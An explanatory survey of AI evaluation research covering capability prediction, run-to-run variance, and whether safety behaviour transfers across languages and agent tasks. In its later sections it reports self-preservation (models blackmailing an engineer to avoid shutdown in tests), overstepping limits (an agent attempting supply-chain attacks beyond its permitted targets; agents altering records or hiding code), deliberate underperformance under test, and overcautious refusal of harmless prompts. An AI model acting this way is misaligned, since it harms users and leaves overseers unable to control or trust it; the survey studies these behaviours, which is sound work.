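This helps explain why the same model can seem both good and bad at reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and 13.3% on the hard part. Zhou and colleagues rated both parts in the supplement to the *Nature* version and found that the easy problems mostly needed reasoning at level 3, while more of the hard ones needed level 4. The model's ability is around these levels, where a small increase in demand causes a large drop in its score.

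### One question worked through

One item in the battery is a medical question about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o rated it 5 for applied science, which includes medicine, and 4 for natural science. It gave 3 each for verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and unusualness, and 2 or lower on the other 13 scales. Of a model's 18 curves, its answer to this question counts towards only the applied science curve, because applied science has the highest rating.

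The simplest forecast compares the ratings with the model's abilities. With an ability of 4.3 in natural science, Llama 3.1 405B has a $\sigma(4.3-4)$, or 57%, chance of meeting that demand. Suppose, for illustration, that its ability is also 4.3 on every other scale. Its chance of meeting the applied-science demand is then $\sigma(4.3-5)$, or 33%, and its chance on a scale rated 0 is 99%. Zhou and colleagues combine these chances with an average that is more sensitive to low values than an ordinary one:

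$$S=\left[\frac{1}{19}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{18}\sigma(\theta_i-d_i)^{r}+g^{r}\right)\right]^{1/r}$$

where $g$ is the chance of guessing correctly and $r=0.25$ worked best. If the question is open-ended, $g$ is 0 and the forecast is 68%. That is probably too high if the question really depends on medical knowledge, because the 13 low ratings pull the average up.

The main assessor is a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. A separate one is trained for each language model, using the 19 numbers for each question and whether the model answered correctly, but not the ability profile. It could learn, for example, that a 5 for applied science usually means failure, whatever the other ratings are. The random forest gives the best forecasts, though the ability profile is useful for explaining a forecast.

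### How good are the forecasts?

Discrimination measures how well an assessor separates a model's successes from its failures. The discrimination score, known as AUROC, is the chance that the assessor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect assessor scores 1.

Calibration measures whether the probabilities match what happens. If an assessor forecasts 80% for a group of questions, the model should get about 80% of them right. To calculate the calibration error, sort the forecasts into ten bands and average the gaps:

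$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ questions fall in band $b$, $\bar p_b$ is their average forecast and $\bar y_b$ is the share the model got right. A good assessor needs both properties, since always forecasting a model's overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all.

Zhou and colleagues compared the demand ratings with two other predictors. One uses the average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. They tested all three on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the assessor's training, and on whole benchmarks left out of it. The last row of the table, taken from the supplement, shows a predictor that uses only GPT-4o's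 rating of the question's difficulty from 1 to 5. All scores are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | Discrimination: familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks | Calibration error: familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.114 |
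| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.121 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 | 0.001 | 0.043 | 0.090 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model separated successes from failures as well as the demand ratings did. On new benchmarks, the demand ratings did clearly better, and the embeddings did worse than guessing, presumably because they had captured which words went with which benchmark. Even so, the best assessor's score of 0.747 means that it ranks a failure above a success about a quarter of the time.

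The embeddings are a weak baseline because averaging them discards word order. On new benchmarks, the single difficulty rating discriminated slightly better than the fine-tuned Llama, and the full set of ratings improved discrimination by only about 0.05 more. Most of what the assessor can predict there seems to come from overall difficulty, although the full set more than halved the calibration error.

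Part of the assessor's success also comes from the format of the tests. Given only unusualness, length and guessability, it scored 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on new benchmarks. People rarely give a chatbot ten options to choose from, so guessability may not help much in ordinary use.

The results don't depend on using GPT-4o as the rater. With ratings from DeepSeek-V3, discrimination was 0.835, 0.809 and 0.739 in the three conditions. GPT-4o was still the easiest model to predict on familiar tasks, so its having rated the questions doesn't fully explain why it was easy to predict.

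Microsoft's summary page *ADeLe* reports that the method has about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's discrimination score on familiar tasks, 0.882, which is not a percentage of correct forecasts. The score on new benchmarks was 0.826.

### Are stronger models easier to predict?

These are the discrimination scores of the demand-based assessor for nine of the 15 models:

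| Model | Correct answers (%) | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.4 | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.6 | 0.785 | 0.733 | 0.716 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.3 | 0.870 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 77.0 | 0.860 | 0.837 | 0.728 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 84.3 | 0.853 | 0.811 | 0.710 |
| R1-Qwen 1.5B (reasoning) | 35.3 | 0.781 | 0.757 | 0.705 |
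| R1-Qwen 14B (reasoning) | 69.8 | 0.828 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| R1-Qwen 32B (reasoning) | 74.8 | 0.841 | 0.812 | 0.703 |

Among models that don't reason at length, the stronger ones were easier to predict in all three conditions. This is some of the best evidence that greater ability can make a model's failures more orderly. But on new benchmarks, predictions for the six reasoning models all scored between 0.68 and 0.73, about the same as predictions for the weakest of the other models. In the R1-Qwen family, going from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters made performance on familiar tasks easier to predict but made no difference on new benchmarks.

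Zhou and colleagues suggest that the battery has too few very hard questions to challenge the best models. This can't be the whole explanation, because R1-Qwen 14B got about as many questions wrong as GPT-4o and was still much harder to predict. The reasoning models, unlike the others, sampled their answers with some randomness, but that doesn't fully explain the difference either, because it should have hurt prediction on familiar tasks too. For R1-Qwen 14B and 32B, the single difficulty rating predicted results on new benchmarks slightly better than all the demand ratings together, so the assessor may have learned patterns of failure specific to the benchmarks it was trained on.

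On new benchmarks, the assessor's probabilities for o1 were still about right on average, with a calibration error of 0.015, but it was poor at picking out the questions o1 would fail. Most leading models now reason before answering, as o1 does, so these results matter more for current systems than the encouraging ones for GPT-4o and Llama.

According to the ability profiles, gains in knowledge came mostly from larger model size, while the reasoning models were stronger at logic, picking out relevant information and understanding people's thinking. The result for understanding people's thinking is based on only about 300 questions.

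### Limits of the method

All 15 models date from early 2025 or before. Microsoft also mentions gains in reasoning for GPT-5, but much stronger models have appeared since. The scales stop at 5, and the battery has few good questions at that level. To fit each curve, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at level 20, and they give this assumed point half the total weight. Any ability estimate well above 5 therefore depends heavily on this assumption, and current models would probably have many such estimates. Zhou and colleagues propose adding a second rubric for levels 5 to 10.

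The battery is also limited to self-contained text questions whose answers a program can check. It leaves out long pieces of writing and questions with several good answers, and includes very little that resembles an agent's work, such as using tools or reacting to what happens on a screen. The "new" benchmarks are new to the assessor, but many are exam-style tests much like the ones it trained on. Zhou and colleagues expect that a battery covering more combinations of demands would make new benchmarks as predictable as familiar tasks. They haven't tested this, and a broader battery wouldn't help with a demand that none of the scales describes.

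Demand ratings can't predict the effects of rewording either. Two phrasings of the same question would normally get the same ratings, so the assessor would give them the same forecast even if the model answered only one of them correctly. Using the assessor on live requests would also take a lot of computation, because although the random forest trains in seconds, rating a single request takes 18 calls to a language model.

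The most important limit for safety is that the assessor predicts only whether an answer will be correct, not whether a model will deceive someone or exceed its instructions. Estimating how often models do these things requires other methods, such as replaying real conversations. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of the paper's co-authors, describes an extension to propensities as particularly exciting for this reason. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues took a step in that direction by adding tendency ratings to their assessors, but those assessors also predict only whether an answer will be correct.

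Zhou and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer could use the public rubrics to decide which questions a capable model should fail, and so give it a believable profile of a weaker one. An assessor trained on those results would underestimate what the model could do on new tasks.

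## How much a model's behaviour varies between repeated runs

A model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, even with the same prompt. An assessor can't tell from the question alone which of these runs will fail, whereas someone who has found an error that recurs on every run can avoid it. It therefore matters what share of a model's errors varies between runs, and whether that share changes as models get stronger.

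### Why the same prompt can give different answers

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a small early difference can grow. Suppose the airline's chatbot gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 as the first word of its reply and "Unfortunately" 0.4. It may then give opposite answers to two customers who type the same question.

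A model's output often varies between runs even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the cause is rounding. Providers process many requests together in a batch, and the contents of the batch affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. The chip rounds after each addition, so a different order can change the last digit of a token's score. If two tokens are nearly tied, that small change can alter which one the software picks.

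Agents have further sources of variation. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that might ask a clarifying question on one run, check the account on another and recommend escalation on a third. Each action changes what the agent sees next. Databases and web pages can also change between runs, even when the random seed is fixed.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

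*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard statistical method to split a model's error into a consistent part and a varying part. Statisticians usually apply this method to a model retrained many times, but the paper applies it to repeated runs of one trained model on the same question.

The simplest version uses squared error on a task that the model either passes (1) or fails (0). If the model passes with probability $p$, its average outcome is $p$, and

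$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Bias is the distance between the average outcome and the right one. Variance measures how far individual runs scatter around the average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error, over all the questions, that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

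Error-incoherence ranges from 0 to 1. For pass-or-fail tasks, it is the chance that the model succeeds when we choose one of its failures at random and rerun that question.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{CE}(y,f)\right]=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\right]}_{\text{variance}}$$

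Here $f$ is the set of probabilities the model gives the options on one run, and $y$ puts all the probability on the correct option. The error $\mathrm{CE}$ is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct option. $\bar f$ is the geometric mean of $f over runs, rescaled to add up to 1, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. When there are several wrong options, a model that is never right can still have variance, because it may pick different wrong options on different runs. The squared-error version gave qualitatively similar results.

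### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models repeatedly answer the same ten questions, and both are right 80% of the time. One always fails the same two questions, while the other has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly.

| Summed over ten questions | Always fails the same two | 80% on every question |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 2 | 2 |
| Bias² | 2 | 0.4 |
| Variance | 0 | 1.6 |
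| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.8 |

The first model scores 8 out of 10 every time and always fails the same two questions, so one run gives a developer enough for instance prediction on this set. The second model allows only rate prediction, and any single run gives a noisy estimate even of the rate, because the model scores exactly 8 only about 30% of the time.

Always forecasting "80%" for the second model gives an average squared error of 0.16, the same as its variance per question. The two match because variance is the part of the squared error that no assessor can remove by studying the question.

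However, the assessor's accuracy is limited by the amount of variance, not its share of the error. A model with a 98% chance of success on every question has an error-incoherence of 0.98, higher than the second model's, but its variance is only about 0.02 per question and its behaviour is much easier to forecast. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called outcome consistency, which does track the amount of variance. It is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks, which gives 1 for the model that always fails the same two questions, 0.36 for the 80% model and 0.92 for the 98% one. So a rise in error-incoherence doesn't by itself mean that a model has become less predictable.

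### What happens when models reason for longer

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which reason before answering, in summer 2025. They took at least 30 samples per question on these tasks:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU
- 500 software tasks from SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes a reported problem and unit tests check the result
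- safety questions about, for example, whether the model would accept being shut down, both as multiple choice and with the options removed

On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the 30 samples came from three runs with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. The measured variance therefore includes the effect of changing the prompt as well as variation between repeated runs.

The questions were sorted into equal groups by how long the model reasoned on average, or by how many actions it took. Error-incoherence rose with length for all the models, though by different amounts. On the software tasks, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less.

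The safety results varied more from one set of questions to another. Hägele and colleagues picked out one extreme case for its high variance, in which Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected on almost every run. A developer who asked that question once would have recorded a firm attitude that the model didn't have. When Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options, there was no single right answer, so they could not calculate bias. Instead, they turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the lists differed. The lists differed more with longer reasoning, with a few exceptions.

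They also trained small transformers, from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Each model took the current position as input and predicted the next step. When the models ran on their own predictions for 2,048 steps, error-incoherence rose over the run. This experiment differs from the others because the models always took the most likely token, so the variation must come from the different starting points rather than from repeated runs of the same problem.

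### Does longer reasoning make failures less consistent?

Models reason for longer and are less accurate on harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain why error-incoherence rises with reasoning length. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this and tried to control for it by comparing runs of the same question. For each question, they split the runs at the median reasoning length. The longer runs had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions.

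This is a better test, but its result may still reflect the questions rather than the models. A short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to any of them. If so, answers from long runs would vary more whoever did the reasoning. The split also doesn't show why some runs were longer. A run may be long because the model started badly and struggled to find an answer.

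To test whether longer reasoning causes erratic failures or only accompanies them, researchers would have to set the length of reasoning themselves. The study came closest to this by varying the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for more or less time. Larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and naturally long runs, but it was in the opposite direction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra thinking in itself makes failures erratic. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets may give a model more chance to backtrack and correct itself. To look for signs of this, they counted how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" while reasoning. More frequent use had no clear relationship with error-incoherence on GPQA and was associated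 with slightly more of it on MMLU.

If a model takes unusually long over a question, its answer is more likely to change on a rerun, whatever the reason. There is much less evidence that making it think for less time would make its answers more consistent.

### Are larger models more consistent?

Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of size using Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, grouping the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and on the easy questions their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, because bias fell with size about as fast as on easy questions while variance fell much more slowly. This last trend is noisy. Results on GPQA were similar. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence also rose slightly with size in Gemma 3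 models, but not in Llama 3 models. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

Part of the result for easy questions may come from errors in the tests' answer keys. Hägele and colleagues assume that every recorded answer is correct. If one is wrong, a model that gives the true answer every time counts as consistently wrong. Strong models make few real mistakes on easy questions, so a few wrong keys could account for much of their measured error and push error-incoherence towards zero.

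Other studies have found mixed results. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran two models three times each on the task of finding the root cause of system faults. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for the stronger model, Sol, than for the weaker one, Luna. Sol's advantage was mainly consistency, as it solved 7–8% of cases on some runs but not others, compared with 32–36% for Luna. With Luna, a single pass by one agent could score anywhere from 62% to 76%, a range wide enough to reverse many comparisons between models.

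Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, as agents on two benchmarks and found that overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Their reliability score also includes how well agents handle faults and reworded instructions and how well they predict whether they will succeed, so it doesn't isolate variation between runs.

Larger models usually have less total variance between runs, since they make fewer of both systematic and erratic errors. The share of their remaining errors that is erratic depends on the task.

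### Averaging several answers

Variance, unlike bias, can be averaged away. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group and bias stayed the same, as the theory predicts. For a group of $E$ answers,

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}/E}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}/E}$$

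If a question has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, as in the example of the 80% model, averaging four answers lowers the error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5 and the total error from 0.20 to 0.08. Taking the majority of three answers would raise that model's accuracy from 80% to about 90%. Neither method would help the model that always fails the same two questions, because it would repeat the same mistake in every answer.

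Averaging over repeated runs works for questions with a fixed set of answers, but an agent can't do this with actions it can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Hägele and colleagues suggest this is one reason to expect inconsistent failures on long tasks, where small deviations add up unless something corrects them, but they didn't test that explanation.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

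Hägele and colleagues wanted their measure to help predict whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a goal nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no consistent goal. They concluded that failures on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that this conclusion relies on the everyday meaning of "incoherent", which differs from what the paper measures. Under the paper's measure, a model with tiny bias and slightly larger variance counts as extremely incoherent even though it almost never fails, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent.

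Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied to the post. He accepted the point about the broken model but argued that the measure is still informative because it describes what failures look like, not how often they happen. If a model's errors are nearly all variance, any unintended goal it pursues will at least differ from one run to the next. This defence is fair but narrow. Incoherence has other meanings, and a model that is incoherent in this sense need not be incoherent in the others. For instance, *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probabilities that seven models gave were consistent with one another, and found that wordings that drew out more reasoning did not change how consistent they were.

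The critics also argue in their post that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein answered that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings. But one of those is the synthetic optimiser, and the other is a survey in which eleven people ranked animals, organisations, famous humans and AI models by intelligence or by coherence. Neither measures how a real language model varies between runs. The third setting does, and its results were mixed, so the critics are more convincing on this point.

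A third objection is that the study does not account for a model that behaves well under test while pursuing some other aim. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about the wrong outcome. This would be true if the runs included situations in which the model acted on its aim, but in tests it passes on purpose, it makes no errors to divide into bias and variance.

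Hägele and colleagues revised both the blog post and the paper. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which he said they had put together hastily. The revised post calls the relationship between incoherence and intelligence "inconsistent" and describes the link between incoherence and long tasks as their most robust finding. The paper's April 2026 revision changes less. Its abstract now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence", which removes some of the ambiguity. It still states that larger models are more incoherent in several settings, and still predicts that AIs are more likely to cause industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. The experiments support a correlation between incoherence and task length much better than they support that prediction.

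### What repeated runs can tell us about untested tasks

Hägele and colleagues compared questions within existing benchmarks. They did not test whether error-incoherence measured on one set of tasks carries over to a new kind of task, and they could calculate bias only where they knew the right outcome. Applying their results to untested requests is therefore an extrapolation. The models they studied are also well behind current ones.

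If the link with length holds for new tasks, one successful trial of a long task is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. If a model fails a task 20% of the time, a developer who runs it once has an 80% chance of missing the failure. The developer would need 14 runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it, and far more to see the rare harmful outputs that matter most for safety.

A model that fails consistently has failures that are easier to find, but they aren't necessarily easier to predict. The developer in the example knew which two questions the first model would fail only because someone had already asked them. The model's consistency helps predict whether it will fail an eleventh question only if its failures follow a pattern that an assessor could learn, such as trouble with dates. Without such a pattern, the best forecast for both models is an 80% chance of a correct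 answer.

A model can behave consistently across runs and still be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 agent runs and found that consistent behaviour generally went with correct answers, but that this reversed on the hardest questions. Of 61 cases in which a model acted consistently on a hard question, 52 (85%) were wrong. Hard questions here are those the models mostly failed, so a majority of wrong answers is expected, but the 85% rate is still a reason not to treat agreement as a safety check on difficult new tasks.

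Repetition also uses up runs that could test new inputs. Suppose a developer can do 3,000 runs of a model that is right 80% of the time. If the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, testing 3,000 different questions once gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, while testing 300 questions ten times gives 2.3. If every question has the same 80% chance, both plans give 0.7. For a fixed number of runs, testing more questions never makes the estimate of the overall rate less precise, but only repeated runs can distinguish these two cases. A sensible plan is to run most tests once and repeat a random sample of them, with extra repeats for the tasks on which the model reasons longest.

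## Whether safe behaviour carries over to new languages, tools and situations

Developers can repeat a safety test to learn how consistently a model behaves on it, but the results don't show whether the model will behave as safely when the same request comes in another language or when it has a new tool.

Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to do only what the user has authorised. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken* that it can fail because it covers fewer situations than pretraining, which leaves a model capable in some situations where its safety training has no effect.

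Suppose the airline trains its chatbot, in English, to check with customers before cancelling a booking. The model also understands Yoruba, and its general ability to follow instructions carries over fairly well to new requests. If the checking behaviour doesn't carry over too, the chatbot will cancel Yoruba speakers' bookings correctly, but without checking with them first.

### Do principles carry over better than examples?

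The mismatch would matter less if safety training taught models the reasons for refusing as well as which requests to refuse. A model that had learned those reasons might work out what to do in a new situation, where memorised refusals alone would give it no guidance.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has reported some evidence that safe behaviour can carry over to new situations. In fictional office scenarios, earlier Claude models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of runs. According to Tech Times' *Anthropic Says 'Evil AI' Narratives Influenced Claude's Blackmail Behavior in Early Tests* (2026), the company began teaching its models the principles behind good decisions alongside examples of good behaviour. Anthropic says this made safe behaviour more consistent, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in these tests.

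Progress on blackmail is weak evidence about new situations, because models improved on the scenarios that exposed the problem. A follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog reports this progress but also describes agents misbehaving in other ways, such as altering records or hiding a code change.

A training experiment that Anthropic published in September 2026 is more convincing, because its test scenarios were not part of the training. Researchers took a copy of Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, from halfway through reinforcement learning and continued training it on a wider range of tasks about respecting limits. Some of these tasks were impossible, and the model earned a reward only by accepting that it had failed.

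They then tested for biased reasoning, meaning selective interpretation of evidence to justify an action. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the halfway copy averaged 5.2, the released version of Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the copy with the extra training averaged 2.8. So caution can carry over to situations outside the training. The experiment is weaker evidence that principles carry over, since the extra tasks rewarded good behaviour in particular cases and didn't teach the reasons for it. Also, a language model did the scoring, and the test used only 12 scenarios.

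### The same request in twelve languages

Translation is a convenient way to test whether safe behaviour carries over, because the right response to a request shouldn't depend on its language. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) started with 500 English prompts on subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, 125 of them harmless. Native speakers translated the prompts into 12 South Asian languages. Ten models answered all 6,000 translated prompts, and GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

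For a given model and prompt, responses in all 12 languages received the same label only 12.8% of the time. This figure makes the models look less consistent than they are, because all 12 labels must match. If a model gave its usual kind of response in each language with probability $q$, independently, all 12 would match with probability $q^{12}$, which is 12.8% when $q$ is about 84%. Labelling errors also reduce the number of matches. If GPT-4o labelled 90% of responses correctly, even a perfectly consistent model would get 12 matching labels only about 28% of the time. In a check of 3,000 responses, GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was moderate (0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

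Models differed widely in how often they gave unsafe responses. Grok-3 did so 1.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 2.6%, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4o mini and 49.5% for Qwen 1.5 7B. On a less strict measure of consistency across languages, scores ranged from 58% for Mistral 7B to 85% for Grok-3.

Some models also became too cautious. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi. The same tendency to refuse would have counted as good behaviour on a test with only harmful requests.

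These results give little evidence about whether safe behaviour transfers from English in particular, because all 60,000 responses are to prompts in South Asian languages. The "unsafe" label also covers misleading statements, so a model that garbles an answer about vaccines because it is bad at the language may count as unsafe. All ten models are more than a year old.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, directly compared a model's behaviour in English with its behaviour in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He gave 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to Llama 3.1 8B in each language. Twenty-five of them tested whether the model would reproduce copyrighted material. It reproduced song lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. A safety score would have counted that failure in the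 model's favour, so Gaikwad left those 25 requests out of his results.

On the other 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe responses in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other five languages, with between 5 and 8 in each. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 0.1% of the time. However, that calculation treats the 375 responses as independent. They come from the same 75 requests, so a few requests that drew unsafe responses in several languages could account for many of the failures. Software did all the translation and labelling, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba responses. Zero unsafe responses in English is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.9%. Gaikwad's experiment is decent evidence that this small model was less safe outside English, but it is not good evidence of the size of the difference.

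### When inability looks like caution

The problem was easy to spot with the Yoruba lyrics but is harder to spot with an agent. If an agent avoids a harmful action, it may have recognised the danger, or it may have failed to find the right button.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, built a test to distinguish safe behaviour from mere inability. They collected 700 risky moments from real phone use, across more than 130 Chinese apps. At each moment, an agent receives the user's instruction, its own recent actions and the current screen, and chooses what to do next. For example, a user has asked for a song, but the app requires a paid subscription. Asking the user is safe, and tapping "subscribe" is unsafe. Tapping an irrelevant part of the screen is neither, although many benchmarks would count it as harmless.

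These are the results for five of the eight agents, on the 684 moments that software could score. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | Score on ordinary phone tasks | Safe | Unsafe | Neither | Safe, when it took either action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 88.0 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 15.9 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 31.4 |
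| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7 | 37.3 | 24.6 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 66.7 |

AutoGLM took slightly fewer unsafe actions than Gemini, but for a different reason. The rate of unsafe actions is a product:

$$P(\text{unsafe})=P(\text{acts})\times P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{acts})$$

where "acts" means taking either the safe or the unsafe action. For Gemini this is 0.724 × 0.143, or 10.4%. For AutoGLM it is 0.285 × 0.333, or 9.5%. Gemini usually acted and usually chose well. AutoGLM chose badly a third of the time but seldom managed to act.

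Tang and colleagues also removed the screenshot from about 200 of the moments. Gemini's unsafe actions fell from 7.5% to 1.0%, while its failures to act rose from 30.0% to 79.8%. A score based only on harmful outcomes would have improved, even though being unable to see the screen doesn't make an agent safer.

Some actions in the "neither" column may have been reasonable ones that the researchers hadn't listed. They found that the agent had asked the user for help in 98 of 2,390 cases. Counting all of these as safe raised each agent's safe rate by at most 4.8 points.

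Across the eight agents, skill at ordinary phone tasks correlated strongly with acting at all (0.91) and weakly with choosing the safe action when they acted (0.24). Tang and colleagues conclude that general ability doesn't predict safe choices. With only eight agents, though, the true correlation between the two could be anything from moderately negative to strongly positive.

In another experiment, which comes close to testing the mismatch directly, they translated the instructions into English and left the screens in Chinese. Gemini acted almost as often as before (67.5% of the time, down from 70.0%), but its unsafe actions rose from 7.5% to 20.5%. Unsafe actions also rose from 8.5% to 17.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 9.0% to 20.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 14.5% to 20.5% for Seed 2.0 Pro. They fell only for Kimi 2.5, from 25.5% to 20.0%.

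Most of these models kept their ability after the change but lost some of their caution. The new language was English, so a lack of training data in it can't be the reason. The mixture of languages may have been unfamiliar, or the translations may have made some instructions sound more like permission.

### What better transfer can expose

A model's safety record can get worse even if only its ability has changed. If AutoGLM learned to act as often as Gemini does, and still chose the unsafe action a third of the times it acted, its rate of unsafe actions would rise from 9.5% to 24%.

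A model can get a clean safety result because it failed to act at all. On 102 of the moments, the safe and unsafe actions were taps on clearly separate parts of the screen, and AutoGLM took no unsafe action. The usual formula for a clean run puts its rate of unsafe actions there below about 2.9%. But AutoGLM took no safe action on any of the 102 either, so these tests don't show what it would choose once it could use those screens.

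A model may pass a safety test only because it can't do the task, so developers who replace it with a stronger model can't rely on that result. A model with better zero-shot transfer can do more of those tasks, and some will be in situations that safety training missed. Better transfer can also make a model safer, because the safe action sometimes takes skill, such as finding the real close button on a deceptive pop-up. To know which effect to expect, testers have to record inability separately from refusal.

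### An agent that went beyond its task

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied a much stronger agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) examines what the model does when it is stuck on a hacking exercise. A language model wrote 100 scenarios, and the researchers ran each one five times. In each scenario, the exercise named the systems GPT-6 Astra was allowed to attack, previous attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other models simulated every tool, so no real systems were at risk. The researchers switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of what the model did.

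GPT-6 Astra tried to get malicious code into an outside open-source project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, although the researchers tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios.

The increase could reflect greater ability as well as greater willingness. Some runs ended with the model stuck at an earlier step, and weaker models presumably get stuck more often. The 0% for GPT-5.5 may therefore partly reflect inability, like AutoGLM's clean record on the phone test.

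Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing and added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The most severe behaviour then fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. So the model mostly respected a limit when the instructions stated it, but often failed to infer the same limit from a list of permitted targets. This makes its behaviour harder to predict in ordinary use, where people seldom list everything they don't want.

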